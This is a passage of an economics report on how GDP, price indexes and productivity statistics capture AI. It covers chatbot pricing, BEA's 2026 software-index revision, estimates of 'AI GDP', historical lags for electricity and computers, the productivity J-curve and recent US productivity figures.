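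Share prices react fastest, and they can reflect a future product years before it adds to GDP. But they depend on what investors know, and a company can keep an internal model secret for some time. They also move with interest rates, competition and enthusiasm about AI. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising, so Alphabet's share price is an imprecise measure of the laboratory's progress. A privately held company gets a new valuation only when it raises money or its shareholders sell shares.

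The clearest sign might be a rise in purchases of computing. If a dollar of research produced five times as much, the company would have a strong reason to spend more, so the flat budget in the example probably wouldn't last. The company would order more chips and cloud services, and some of that spending would show up in GDP within a few quarters. But rivals that feared falling behind would also order more, so the orders alone wouldn't show which company had made the breakthrough.

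A careful analyst who tracked all these signs would probably notice a fivefold acceleration well before it showed up in GDP, especially if revenue, pay and computing purchases all jumped at once. The signs would help least if a rich company kept its budget steady for a year and told nobody what its new model could do.

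## How do statisticians price AI and other digital services, and what do they miss?

Unlike in-house research, a chatbot subscription has a price, but it is hard to tell whether that price, adjusted for quality, has risen or fallen. If the fee stays at $20 a month while the model becomes twice as useful, customers arguably pay half as much for the same thing.

### Following the same product

BLS builds its consumer price index (CPI) mainly by following matched models. Its staff choose a specific product, such as one version of a spreadsheet program, and record its price every month. When that version is no longer sold, they replace it with another. If the old one cost $100 and the new one costs $120, they must decide how much of the extra $20 pays for better quality. The product's price index stays the same if they attribute all of it to quality and rises 20 percent if they attribute none.

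Matching can pick up quality improvements that nobody measures directly. *Measurement of "Computer Software and Accessories" Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026) explains how this works for software sold in separate versions. When a version with new features comes out, sellers have to discount the old one. BLS records the discount, which in a competitive market should match what the new features are worth to buyers. The official price index for consumer software fell by about 5.3 percent a year for a quarter century.

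Subscriptions weaken this mechanism because the company updates every customer's software at once and stops selling the old version, so BLS has no discount to record. AI features add another problem because many companies include them in a flat fee, even though each query costs the company money. Suppose customers double their use and the company raises its fee from $20 to $25 to cover the computing. BLS records a 25 percent price increase, but the price per query has fallen by 37.5 percent.

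Statisticians can also adjust for quality directly with the hedonic method, in which they compare many models to estimate how much buyers pay for each characteristic. If 100 gigabytes of extra storage typically adds $10 to a laptop's price, and a new laptop costs the same as the old one but has 200 gigabytes more, its quality-adjusted price has fallen by $20. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, the official price index for computers fell by about three quarters between 2005 and 2018, although few buyers were spending three quarters less on a computer.

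BLS makes no explicit quality adjustment for consumer software. Such an adjustment would be difficult for a chatbot, because its usefulness depends on qualities such as judgment and accuracy, which are much harder to measure than gigabytes.

The price index also misses the gain from a new product becoming available, because a product can enter the index only after it goes on sale. Korinek and McKelvey cite a 1999 study by the economist Jerry Hausman, which found that BLS's telecommunications index rose about 2.3 percentage points a year too fast because it left out mobile phones.

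### The software index that BEA replaced

Between November 2025 and March 2026, BEA's price index for "computer software and accessories" rose at an annualized rate of 73 percent. Barbarino and colleagues calculate that this added 0.66 percentage points to core inflation, which excludes food and energy and was 4.4 percent.

BEA had taken the index straight from the CPI, where it also covered flash drives and blank discs, although BEA's own category contains no such hardware. Flash drives had become about 70 percent more expensive since November, largely because data centers were buying so much memory. Software and accessories also made up 1.2 percent of core consumer spending in BEA's figures but only 0.035 percent in the CPI, so BEA was using an index designed for a tiny part of household budgets to deflate a category with 34 times the weight.

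Barbarino and colleagues estimate that removing the hardware would lower the increase from 73 to 52 percent, but this correction looks wrong. They give hardware 30 percent of the weight and calculate that its price rose 70.6 percent, while the price of software rose 74.3 percent. An index of software alone would therefore have risen 74.3 percent. They get 52 percent by subtracting the hardware's contribution without giving its weight to software, which is the same as assuming that hardware prices did not change.

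Barbarino and colleagues' adjustment for quality matters much more. They compare successive models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a range of benchmarks (standard tests of AI performance) and find an average improvement of 39.4 percent over the four months. If a quarter of that carried over to consumer software, quality rose by about 10 percent, or 33 percent at an annualized rate, and the increase in software prices drops from 74 to 31 percent. If half carried over, the increase nearly disappears. They chose these proportions as illustrations, and nobody knows the right one.

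On September 30, 2026, BEA replaced the index in its annual update. The new index combines the old CPI series with two producer price indexes, one for video game publishing and one for web hosting and similar services. BEA said the combination better reflects what the category contains.

*美国要改“统计方法”了！* (龙, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Goldman Sachs expected the switch to lower core inflation for May 2026 by 0.05 to 0.1 points. Goldman thought software's contribution would still be about 0.1 points too high. UBS complained that BEA had chosen to revise series that were pushing inflation up, while leaving other doubtful ones alone. BEA had not yet published the weights of the new index's three parts, so neither bank could check it properly. The new mix of products is probably better, but BEA announced no adjustment for AI features.

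The same update changed how BEA measures portfolio management. BEA used to deflate investors' fees with a producer price index that rose with the stock market. It now estimates the quantity of the service from hours worked in the industry. Bloomberg Economics expected this to add 0.02 points to GDP growth in 2025 and 0.09 points to annualized growth in the first quarter of 2026 (杨, 2026, *降通胀靠统计局？*). But if AI lets advisers serve twice as many clients in the same hours, BEA will record no additional service, and it will record less service if firms then cut their advisers' hours.

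### How far a price error moves GDP

A price index that rises too fast makes real growth too low. For a product that final users buy, the effect on the whole economy is approximately

error in GDP growth = product's share of GDP × error in its price growth

The table gives the effect in percentage points a year.

| Product's share of GDP | Price growth 5 points too high | Price growth 20 points too high | Price growth 50 points too high |
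|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.7% | 0.035 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Consumer software is about 0.7 percent of GDP. If a quarter of the benchmark gains carried over, BEA understated annualized GDP growth by about 0.2 points during those four months. This is a large error for such a small category, but only a sixth of the average revision to quarterly growth.

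Errors in pricing imported products mostly cancel in real GDP. If BEA misses an improvement in imported AI chips, it understates both real investment and real imports, which it subtracts from GDP. The errors cancel only if BEA makes the same error in both price indexes.

For intermediate inputs, a price error moves growth from one industry to another. The law firm from the first section buys $100 of AI services and sells $300 of wills. The next year, all the dollar amounts and the number of wills are the same, but the price of AI has halved, so $100 buys twice as much AI service. The table shows real value added in the second year, in first-year prices, with a correct price index for AI and with one that does not reflect the price drop. It ignores what the AI company itself buys.

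| | Correct index | Index that misses the change |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | $200 | $100 |
| Law firm | $100 | $200 |
| Total | $300 | $300 |

With the wrong index, the AI company seems to have stagnated, and the law firm seems to produce more from its inputs than it does. Real GDP is $300 either way because households bought the same wills. The total would be wrong only if BEA also mismeasured the wills, for example by missing that they had become more reliable.

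### Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of AI output

Korinek and McKelvey try to measure what AI would look like in the accounts if statisticians adjusted fully for its quality. They build their estimate in three steps:

1. They start with the $219 billion of computing from the previous section, which they estimated from data centers' electricity use and split equally between serving users and research. A separate estimate from worldwide chip sales roughly agrees after they adjust it for geography.
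2. For the half that serves users, they take prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Each month they compare the cheapest price per token (a word or part of a word) at each level of benchmark performance. This price falls by about 97 percent a year. But the answers that models give to benchmark questions also get about 2.2 times longer every year, so the price of an answer falls by about 94 percent.
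3. For research and training, they make the adjustment for better algorithms described in the previous section.

A 94 percent fall in price means a dollar buys about 16 times as much a year later. Spending grew 2.4-fold in 2025, so the real output of AI that serves users grew about 39-fold. Combining this with the ninefold growth in training gives total growth of about 2,300 percent.

They then calculate an "AI GDP" by imagining that all AI activity takes place on an island that sells AI services to the human economy and buys electricity and labor from it. The table shows their figures for 2025.

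| Component | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Research and training | 109.6 |
| Sales of AI services | 164.4 |
| Minus electricity | 11.9 |
| Minus labor for AI services | 11.0 |
| Minus data center labor | 0.4 |
| **AI GDP** | **250.7** |

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI GDP grew by about 145 percent in 2025 in current dollars, and by about 2,660 percent in real terms. They have little data on AI companies' sales, so they assume sales are 1.5 times the cost of computing. The current-dollar figure therefore follows spending on computing almost exactly, whether or not customers are getting good value.

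Real AI GDP, measured in 2023 prices, rises from $42 billion in 2023 to $31.2 trillion in 2025, about as much as the whole US economy produced. Nobody would have paid $31 trillion for that AI in 2023. The number follows correctly from the method, but the method values an enormous quantity of AI at the price people paid when there was little of it.

Korinek and McKelvey calculate that real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the quality gains had passed straight into final output. They present this as an upper bound, and they don't claim that the present error matters much for the headline figures.

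Even this upper bound depends heavily on how often the prices are updated. AI computing was about 0.3 percent of GDP in 2024, so a 24-fold increase would add 7 percent to GDP at 2024 prices but 0.7 percent at 2025 prices. BEA's formula takes the geometric mean of the two growth factors, 1.07 and 1.007, which gives growth of 3.8 percent, close to Korinek and McKelvey's figure. But if the growth was spread evenly over the year, repeating the calculation every quarter gives only about 1.6 percent for the year, because each step uses more recent prices.

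### Are higher benchmark scores worth anything?

The 94 percent figure refers to the price of reaching a given benchmark score, but people don't buy AI for its benchmark scores. Conversable Economist objects that faster and more powerful AI may be worth a lot up to some point and much less beyond it. For example, a lawyer who already gets an accurate will from an AI model gains little from one that can also solve harder mathematics problems.

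The prices do set lower and upper limits on the gain to users. In 2024, serving users took about $45 billion of computing. By 2025 the same output cost about $3 billion, so users could have bought it again and saved $42 billion, which is the lower limit. They actually used about $110 billion of computing in 2025, and that output would have cost $1.75 trillion at 2024 prices. The difference of $1.6 trillion is the upper limit, because users would have bought far less at 2024 prices.

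The gain from cheaper AI was therefore between 0.1 and 5 percent of GDP, if the price index is right. If all the extra use were a response to lower prices along a demand curve with constant elasticity, the gain would be about $200 billion, or 0.7 percent of GDP. That is a rough guess because many people started using AI for reasons other than price.

The index may also fall too fast. It follows the cheapest model at each level of performance, and customers who stay with a more expensive one don't get the full saving. Small new models might also match older, larger ones on benchmarks but do worse at real work. On the other hand, a new top level of performance enters the index only in the month after its launch, so it leaves out the benefit of being able to do tasks no model could do before.

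Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain, but argue that growth would still be extraordinary if they had overstated quality somewhat. That seems right for AI's productive capacity. A review of their work, *Measuring the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It*, suggests reading the growth rates as signals of that capacity rather than as growth in GDP or welfare. It also proposes that official AI accounts give a range for each figure to show how much it depends on the assumptions.

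### Why products that become cheap lose weight

Even a perfect price index might not make a technological revolution look dramatic in GDP. In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, Wentworth (2021) imagines an economy that produces three units each of apples and brass, at $1 a unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and people buy 15 units instead of three. At the old prices, GDP triples from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it rises by only 36 percent, from $3.30 to $4.50, because each unit of brass now counts for only 10 cents.

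Wentworth concludes that real GDP mainly measures growth in the products that technology has changed least. On this view, GDP could look smooth in hindsight even after a huge jump in AI, because statisticians would calculate it using prices from after the jump.

In 1996, however, BEA stopped using the prices of a single year for the US figures and began chaining its estimates, which means calculating each period's growth from the prices of that period and the one before. In the brass example, chaining gives growth of 102 percent. A reader commenting on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* points out that BEA made the change partly because of the steep fall in computer prices. With chaining, a later fall in the price of AI doesn't erase growth that BEA has already recorded. Wentworth mentions chaining but thinks his conclusion still roughly holds over long periods.

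His argument works better for future growth. Suppose the same breakthrough happens four years in a row, each time cutting the price of brass by 90 percent and raising its output fivefold, while nothing changes for apples. The table applies BEA's formula to this case.

| Year | Brass's share of spending beforehand | Growth in real GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 102% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 20% | 41% |
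| 4 | 11% | 23% |

Brass production grows at the same rate every year, but it adds less and less to GDP because people spend less on brass each year. If they responded to the lower price by buying more than ten times as much, its share would rise instead. AI's share has been rising so far, since spending on AI computing more than doubled in both 2024 and 2025. But AI could follow the path of computer chips, which Korinek and McKelvey note remained a modest share of the economy for decades because their price for a given performance fell almost as fast as output grew.

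Some of Wentworth's readers think GDP should give cheap products less weight. One argues that transistors in 1960 were used for important work, such as planning moon missions, while the extra ones today let people watch short videos in high definition. Another shows mathematically that real GDP growth measures improvements in welfare well over short periods, because a product's price reflects what one more unit of it is worth. Both may be right about welfare. Wentworth replies that his question is whether smooth GDP growth is evidence of smooth technological progress, and on that question he has the better argument.

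### New products that slow growth down

Philip Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, thinks the problem goes deeper than price measurement. As Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, explains, real consumption growth is an average of the growth rates of all products, weighted by their shares of spending:

growth = (share of product 1 × growth of product 1) + (share of product 2 × growth of product 2) + …

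Suppose an economy produces only food, and food production grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents string quartets, and the number of performances grows by 1 percent a year. Once people spend half their money on music, GDP growth is (0.5 × 5) + (0.5 × 1), or 3 percent. As people get used to plentiful food, they spend a larger share of their money on music, and GDP growth falls toward 1 percent. They have as much food as they would have had anyway, plus the music, but GDP grows more slowly than if nobody had invented quartets.

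This could happen with AI if it produced a stream of new products, each scarce when people started to want it. Old products might become almost free, but by then people would be spending their money on other things. Trammell estimates a roughly one in four chance that, even if AI automated all work, GDP growth would rise no more than about tenfold, or would fall. The chance rises to about one half when he includes the possibility that something in fixed supply holds growth back.

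The argument depends on new products growing more slowly than old ones, and Trammell admits that many new ones, including semiconductors, have grown faster. He thinks slow growth is still plausible because researchers must divide their time among more products, and because companies often learn to make a new product cheaply only by making a lot of it. Spending patterns also usually take years to change. Trammell accepts that GDP tracks prosperity well within a country over short periods, so his argument applies better to the decades after an AI takeoff than to its first few quarters.

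### What free services are worth

Free AI services add nothing to GDP directly, because the computing behind them counts as an intermediate input and brings in no sales. Korinek and McKelvey include this computing in their estimate because they start from electricity use rather than sales, but they value it at cost rather than by its worth to users.

The GDP-B project (the B stands for "benefits") tries to measure what digital services are worth to their users. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues ask people how much money they would accept to go without a service for a set period, and sometimes pay some of them to give it up. They then add the estimated benefit to GDP. They found that counting Facebook this way would have raised US growth by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year.

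Collis and Brynjolfsson also used a survey to estimate that generative AI gave American consumers about $97 billion in benefits beyond what they paid in 2024, or 0.3 percent of GDP. If that benefit built up over two years, it would have added about 0.15 percentage points a year to a measure of growth that included it.

These estimates depend on what researchers ask people to give up. Someone might accept very little money to stop using one chatbot, because another does nearly the same job, but want a lot to give up all of them. People also find it hard to put a price on something they have never paid for. Better surveys would help count the missing value of free products, but Trammell points out that they would not stop new, slow-growing products from pulling down measured growth.

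There is also a good reason to leave these benefits out of GDP. GDP measures market production, and people have always got more value from many goods than they paid for them. Counting that extra value for free AI but not for goods such as clean water would overstate AI's importance.

### The earlier debate, and whether AI is different

Economists had a similar argument when US productivity growth slowed after 2004. Some suspected that the statistics were missing gains from smartphones and free internet services, which were spreading at the time. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) and Syverson (2017) found that the measurement errors were real but much too small to explain the slowdown.

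A measurement error can explain a slowdown in growth only if the error gets larger. If statisticians miss half a percentage point of growth every year, measured growth is too low both before and after the slowdown begins, and the slowdown looks the same. Byrne and colleagues found that errors in the prices of computers and related equipment were also large before 2004, and mattered more then because the United States made more of the equipment itself. Correcting them made the slowdown in labor productivity slightly larger.

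Syverson estimated that by 2015 the productivity slowdown had reduced US output by nearly $3 trillion a year, far more than any reasonable estimate of what free digital services were worth. He also found that productivity had slowed in dozens of countries, and that it had not slowed more in those that used or produced more information technology.

Korinek and McKelvey accept these findings but think AI could turn out differently if it replaces human labor instead of depending on it. They expect buyers to start comparing AI prices with human wages instead of last year's AI prices. AI prices might then fall more slowly, and more of the growth would show up as ordinary sales.

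But measurement errors could also become much larger in that case. Suppose a household pays a lawyer $300 for a will one year, and the next year a similar household gets an equally good will from an AI service for $20. If BLS treats the two as different products and neither price has changed, the price index stays flat even though a will now costs 93 percent less. If the second household spends the $280 it saved on restaurant meals, measured real GDP is the same in both years, even though the second year's output includes the same quality of will and $280 more in meals.

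This kind of error grows as AI takes over more work. If 5 percent of consumer spending moved in one year to AI services that did the same job for a tenth of the price, a price index that never compared the old and new services would miss a 4.5 percent fall in the cost of living. Consumer spending is about two thirds of GDP, so measured real GDP growth would be about 3 points too low. BLS could avoid the error by treating the AI-written will as a cheaper version of the lawyer's, but its staff would first have to decide that the two were equally good.

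## How long did electricity and computers take to appear in productivity data?

Electric motors first drove factory machinery in the early 1880s, but productivity in American manufacturing did not start rising quickly until after the First World War. Computers were also slow to appear in productivity data. In both cases, most of the delay came from the decades businesses needed to reorganize around the technology. For computers, poor early data and cautious forecasting then added another four or five years.

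### Electricity

The economic historian Paul David made electricity the standard comparison for computers in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, and returned to the history in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000). Thomas Edison built generating stations in New York and London in 1881, and according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, electric motors were driving factory machinery about two years later. The table shows how slowly these motors spread in the United States.

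| Year | Electricity's share of power in US factories |
|---|---|
| End of the 1880s | Under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

The last two figures come from *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999), which also explains why the early motors did so little for productivity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long steel shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to the machines. At first, factory owners mostly added electric motors to this system. In the "group drive" arrangement, each motor turned a shorter shaft that served a group of machines. This saved some energy, but the factory stayed much the same.

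The big gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine has its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so owners could build light single-story buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Materials moved through faster, and one department could change its equipment without stopping the rest. But owners needed new buildings to get all of these gains, and many old ones were still usable. Electricity also stayed fairly expensive for a long time. Its real price fell by only 1.3 percent a year from 1892 to 1902, then by 6.8 percent a year over the next decade and 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920.

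Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1 percent a year. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few isolated inventions. Productivity across the whole private economy rose only 22 percent over the decade, or 2 percent a year, because that figure also includes farms, shops and offices, where growth was slower.

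Electricity was probably not the only cause. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the war and the laws that followed, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than ten years before. Employers had a strong reason to use labor more efficiently, and they were investing heavily in new plants anyway. Individual factories provide more direct evidence of electricity's effect. Damron finds in *Gains from factory electrification* that manufacturers in North Carolina who electrified raised their productivity relative to those who did not.

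The productivity surge came about 38 years after the first power stations. Slow statistics did not cause the delay, because the national accounts did not exist yet and David and Wright rely on estimates that John Kendrick published in 1961.

### Computers

The economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* in July 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Part of the explanation for this puzzle is that computers were still a small share of the equipment that businesses owned. They provided 0.56 percent of the services of US business equipment in 1979, 4.9 percent in 1985 and 13.8 percent in 1990. David compares computer adoption in the late 1980s to factory electrification around 1900.

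Daniel Sichel, an economist David cites, estimated how much such a small stock could add to growth. From 1987 to 1993, income from computer hardware was about 0.9 percent of national output, and the hardware stock grew 17 percent a year. For software, the figures were 0.7 percent and 15 percent. Hardware and software together therefore added (0.009 × 17) + (0.007 × 15), or about 0.26 percentage points a year, to output growth.

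Computers were also expensive to use. David reports that owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price, counting support, training and the time staff spent working out what it could do. In the 1980s general-purpose computers displaced machines designed for a single office task, such as word processing. Offices produced better-looking documents, but most did not change how groups of people worked together, much like factories that used electric motors to turn their old shafts.

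Labor productivity growth roughly doubled around 1995, from about 1.5 percent a year to nearly 3 percent, and stayed high until 2004. The acceleration came eight years after Solow's remark, about 24 years after the first microprocessor, and more than 40 years after the first commercial computers of the early 1950s. The length of these historical delays depends a good deal on the starting date chosen.

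### What forecasters knew at the time

The boom of the late 1990s is the best test of how quickly modern statistics reveal a change in trend. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, collected the productivity figures available to economists each January. The table gives growth in percent. Fourth-quarter data were not out by January, so Edge and colleagues estimated that quarter from the previous three.

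| Year | As known the following January | As known in January 2000 | As known in January 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 1996 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 1997 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 1998 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1999 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 2000 | 4.4 | Not covered | 2.8 |

Productivity grew 2.5 percent in 1996, but the data did not show this until January 1999. In January 1997, the latest figures put growth at 0.7 percent for 1996 and 0.2 percent for 1995, a figure statisticians had already cut from 1.1 percent. Productivity growth seemed to be slowing.

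Official forecasters revised their estimates of long-run productivity growth as the data changed. The next table shows their estimates at the start of each year, in percent a year.

| | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office (CBO) | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| White House Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
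| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The White House economists raised their estimate by just 0.1 points in the first four years and by 0.7 points in the fifth. Recognition therefore took four to five years from 1995. The CBO then raised its estimate too far, to 2.7 percent in early 2001, when growth for 2000 stood at 4.4 percent, and cut it to 2.2 percent a year later.

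The jump in early 2000 came just after BEA's 1999 comprehensive revision, which began counting software as investment. Changes of method in that revision added 0.4 points to annual GDP growth in 1987–1994 but only 0.2 points in 1995–1998, so they made the acceleration look slightly smaller. Respondents to the Survey of Professional Forecasters said the revision had raised their long-run growth estimates by about 0.2 points on average. Most of the change in their view of productivity seems to have come from the revised data and another strong year.

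Edge and colleagues found that a very simple rule reproduces the forecasters' behavior:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

If the true trend rises from 1.5 to 3 percent and productivity then grows exactly 3 percent every year, the estimated trend reaches 1.7 percent after one year and 2.2 percent after five, and takes nearly six years to close half the gap. This slow adjustment is reasonable because most surprises in productivity data are noise.

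The rule also helps to separate the effect of bad data from the effect of caution. With the figures available in January 1997, it gives a trend of 1.0 percent, and with the figures as revised by 2004, it gives 1.7. Bad data explain that gap. But by January 2000 both versions give 1.9 percent, so a cautious forecaster with perfect data would still have been well short of the true growth rate. (The White House economists were about as slow to notice the slowdown of the 1970s. They lowered their estimate in steps from 2.8 percent in 1971 to 1.5 percent in 1979.)

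After a 10-point jump, the same rule would raise the trend estimate by 1.15 points in the first year, about as much as forecasters raised theirs in the whole decade after 1995. Forecasters would presumably abandon the rule after such a large surprise. But four or five years is a fair guide for an AI boom the size of the computer boom.

Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in July 1996 that computers and telecommunications had fundamentally changed the American economy. The productivity figures published at the time did not support his claim, but he turned out to be right about the boom. David wrote in January 2000 that even the optimists among academic economists were waiting to see whether the faster growth would last.

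The CBO has moved earlier this time. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that the CBO first added an adjustment for AI to its productivity forecast in February 2026. Acting on expectations removes the delay in recognizing a change in productivity growth, but leads to more false alarms. CSIS estimates that if the recent rise in productivity growth proves temporary, the federal government could have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years.

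### The productivity J-curve

Reorganizing can also make a firm's productivity look lower than it is. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million of goods a year. In the first year of a new technology, ten of them stop producing goods and redesign the firm's routines instead. Recorded output falls to $9 million, and measured productivity falls 10 percent. But the new routines are an asset, perhaps worth the $1 million of lost output, in which case the firm produced as much as before.

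The next year all 100 workers go back to production, and the better routines add $0.3 million. Recorded output is $10.3 million, a rise of 14 percent. Some of the rise comes from the ten workers returning. The rest looks like a gain in efficiency, because statisticians have no record of the capital that produced it. On a graph, the error dips and then rises above zero, roughly in the shape of a J.

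Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in a draft of *The Productivity J-Curve*, give a formula for the error in total factor productivity growth:

measured growth − true growth = (*c* × growth of uncounted capital) − (*i* × growth of uncounted investment)

Here *c* is the income that the uncounted capital earns and *i* is the uncounted investment, both as shares of output. The numbers below are invented.

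| Stage | Uncounted capital | Uncounted investment | Error in growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1% of output, growing 20% | 2% of output, growing 50% | −0.8 points |
| Later | 6% of output, growing 10% | 4% of output, not growing | +0.6 points |
| Settled | 5% of output, growing 2% | 5% of output, growing 2% | 0 |

Measured productivity growth is too low while firms are rapidly increasing investment that the statistics don't count. It is too high once that investment levels off and the capital is in use. If the uncounted investment and capital grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even though the investment is still uncounted.

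Since nobody records this investment, Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from share prices. If a company's market value rises by $10 for each dollar of software it owns, they treat most of the other $9 as the value of training, routines and other assets that came with the software. They took the figure of about $10 from an earlier study of computers, which estimated roughly $12 with a standard error of $4.

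On that assumption, the draft estimates that true total factor productivity was 18 percent above the measured level at the start of 2017 because of software, and that computer hardware added another 4.4 percent. By 2016, software investment was still speeding up, which made measured growth about 0.9 points a year too low, while hardware investment had slowed, which made it about 0.2 points too high. Research spending also brings a lot of uncounted investment, but it has grown so steadily that the errors nearly cancel. The final version, *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021), lowers the combined gap for software and hardware to 15.9 percent at the end of 2017.

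These estimates depend on the stock market valuing companies correctly. A high share price can also come from market power or investors' enthusiasm, and the method would count either as hidden capital. In the draft, the market value attached to a dollar of research varies widely from year to year, along with share prices in general. Using the method on AI companies during a stock market boom would be particularly risky.

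The effect also seems to occur mostly in the US. *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to listed firms in five countries in 2006–2020. It finds that software caused US productivity growth to be understated by up to 1.4 percentage points a year, with much smaller errors in France, Germany, Britain and Japan. The software data are rough, because each firm's software is estimated from its industry's average.

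The J-curve is a popular explanation for Solow's puzzle, but the draft's figures do not fit it well. The gap between measured and true productivity becomes noticeable only in the 1990s, after Solow's remark. The understatement from software was largest at the end of that decade, when measured productivity was booming. So uncounted investment made the computer boom look smaller than it was but did not hide it.

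Syverson wrote for the Economic Innovation Group that the understatement can last well over a decade, so slow measured growth would not show that AI has no effect. This is true, but the theory is also hard to refute as a result, because almost any growth rate fits some point on the curve.

However, a J-curve could not keep a very large takeoff out of the statistics for long. For a 10-point rise in growth to go unmeasured, firms would have to increase their uncounted investment by about 10 percent of GDP in the first year, and by at least as much again each year after that. Within a few years, they would be using a third of the economy's output to reorganize themselves.

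### Will AI spread faster?

AI has reached individual users faster than computers did. In a national survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, about 55 percent of American adults under 65 used generative AI in August 2025, less than three years after the release of ChatGPT. They estimate that adoption was about 20 percent for personal computers three years after the first mass-market model, and about 30 percent for the internet at the same stage. People could use AI on the phones and computers they already had, whereas a factory owner adopting electricity had to wait for power lines and then put up a new building.

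Use by businesses was much lower. The Census Bureau found that about 10 percent of US firms used AI to produce goods or services in mid-2025, up from about 4 percent in the fall of 2023. If that growth rate continued, the share would pass 50 percent in 2028. Electric power took 38 years to reach 50 percent. David notes that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after it passes that level, though he warns against using the electric motor's history to predict the timing of anything else.

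A firm can count as an AI user while using it very little, so the comparison favors AI. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, workers used generative AI in only about 6 percent of their working hours. Many firms may be at the group-drive stage, with a chatbot added to routines designed for people. Coyle (2025), in *Measuring AI’s economic impact*, says that nobody systematically collects data on what firms use AI for or which of them use AI agents. Such data would show whether firms are reorganizing.

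AI might also shorten the reorganization. It can write the software that connects it to a company's old systems, convert records and train staff. People had to do all of this for computers, and they had to redesign factories for electric motors without help from the motors. Companies may also need to reorganize less around an AI system that can do a whole job than around a tool that makes an employee somewhat faster. But managers still have to decide who is responsible for mistakes, change contracts and persuade people to work differently, and AI cannot do much of that for them.

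The price of AI has fallen far faster than the price of electricity did. In 1998, the economist Jack Triplett argued that computer prices were also falling too fast for the comparison with electricity to be useful. David replied that the pace depended on how easily firms could change everything else about production. The faster fall in AI prices may therefore matter less than it seems, because a lower price for AI doesn't provide the other things firms need, such as trained electricians.

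Regulation can speed up or slow down the adoption of a technology. Electrification sped up after 1914 partly because regulation moved from town governments to the states, which allowed utilities to build large regional networks. A rule that a licensed professional must check each decision would slow the adoption of AI in medicine or law, while clear liability rules could make firms more willing to use it.

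The delay will probably differ a lot between industries. AI use is highest in information, finance and professional services and lowest in mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants, according to the 2025 Census data that Syverson uses. A software company could reorganize within a year or two, since most of its work is already on computers. A construction company might wait for robots, which need factories to build them.

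## Do the US figures for 2025 and 2026 already show an effect of AI?

Economists broadly accept that US productivity growth has picked up, from 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s to about 2.2 percent since mid-2022. They disagree about whether AI caused any of the increase, and several who tested this on the same official data reached different conclusions.

| Period | Growth in labor productivity |
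|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

The first three figures come from BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) of November 5, which includes BEA's annual update. Reuters reported the last one on December 8. Quarterly rates have varied much more. *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* (Fleming, 2026) gives an annualized rate of 0.8 percent for the first quarter of 2026, and the third-quarter rate was 4.9 percent.

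None of the yearly figures is extraordinary. BLS puts average productivity growth since 1947 at 2.2 percent a year, so the recent pace is fast only compared with the slow decade before the pandemic. The size of the pickup depends on which slow years are used as the baseline. CSIS compares 2.4 percent since 2022 with 1.3 percent in 2013–2019 and gets a rise of 1.1 points, while Syverson gets 0.7.

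### Brynjolfsson's case that AI is visible

In February 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, wrote in the *Financial Times* that the AI productivity takeoff had become visible. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) sets out his argument. BLS had just cut its count of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while tracking estimates put fourth-quarter GDP growth at 3.7 percent. Brynjolfsson reasoned that if the economy was producing more with hardly any extra workers, productivity must have jumped. He put its growth in 2025 at about 2.7 percent, nearly double the average of the past decade, and concluded that the United States was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve into a "harvest phase".

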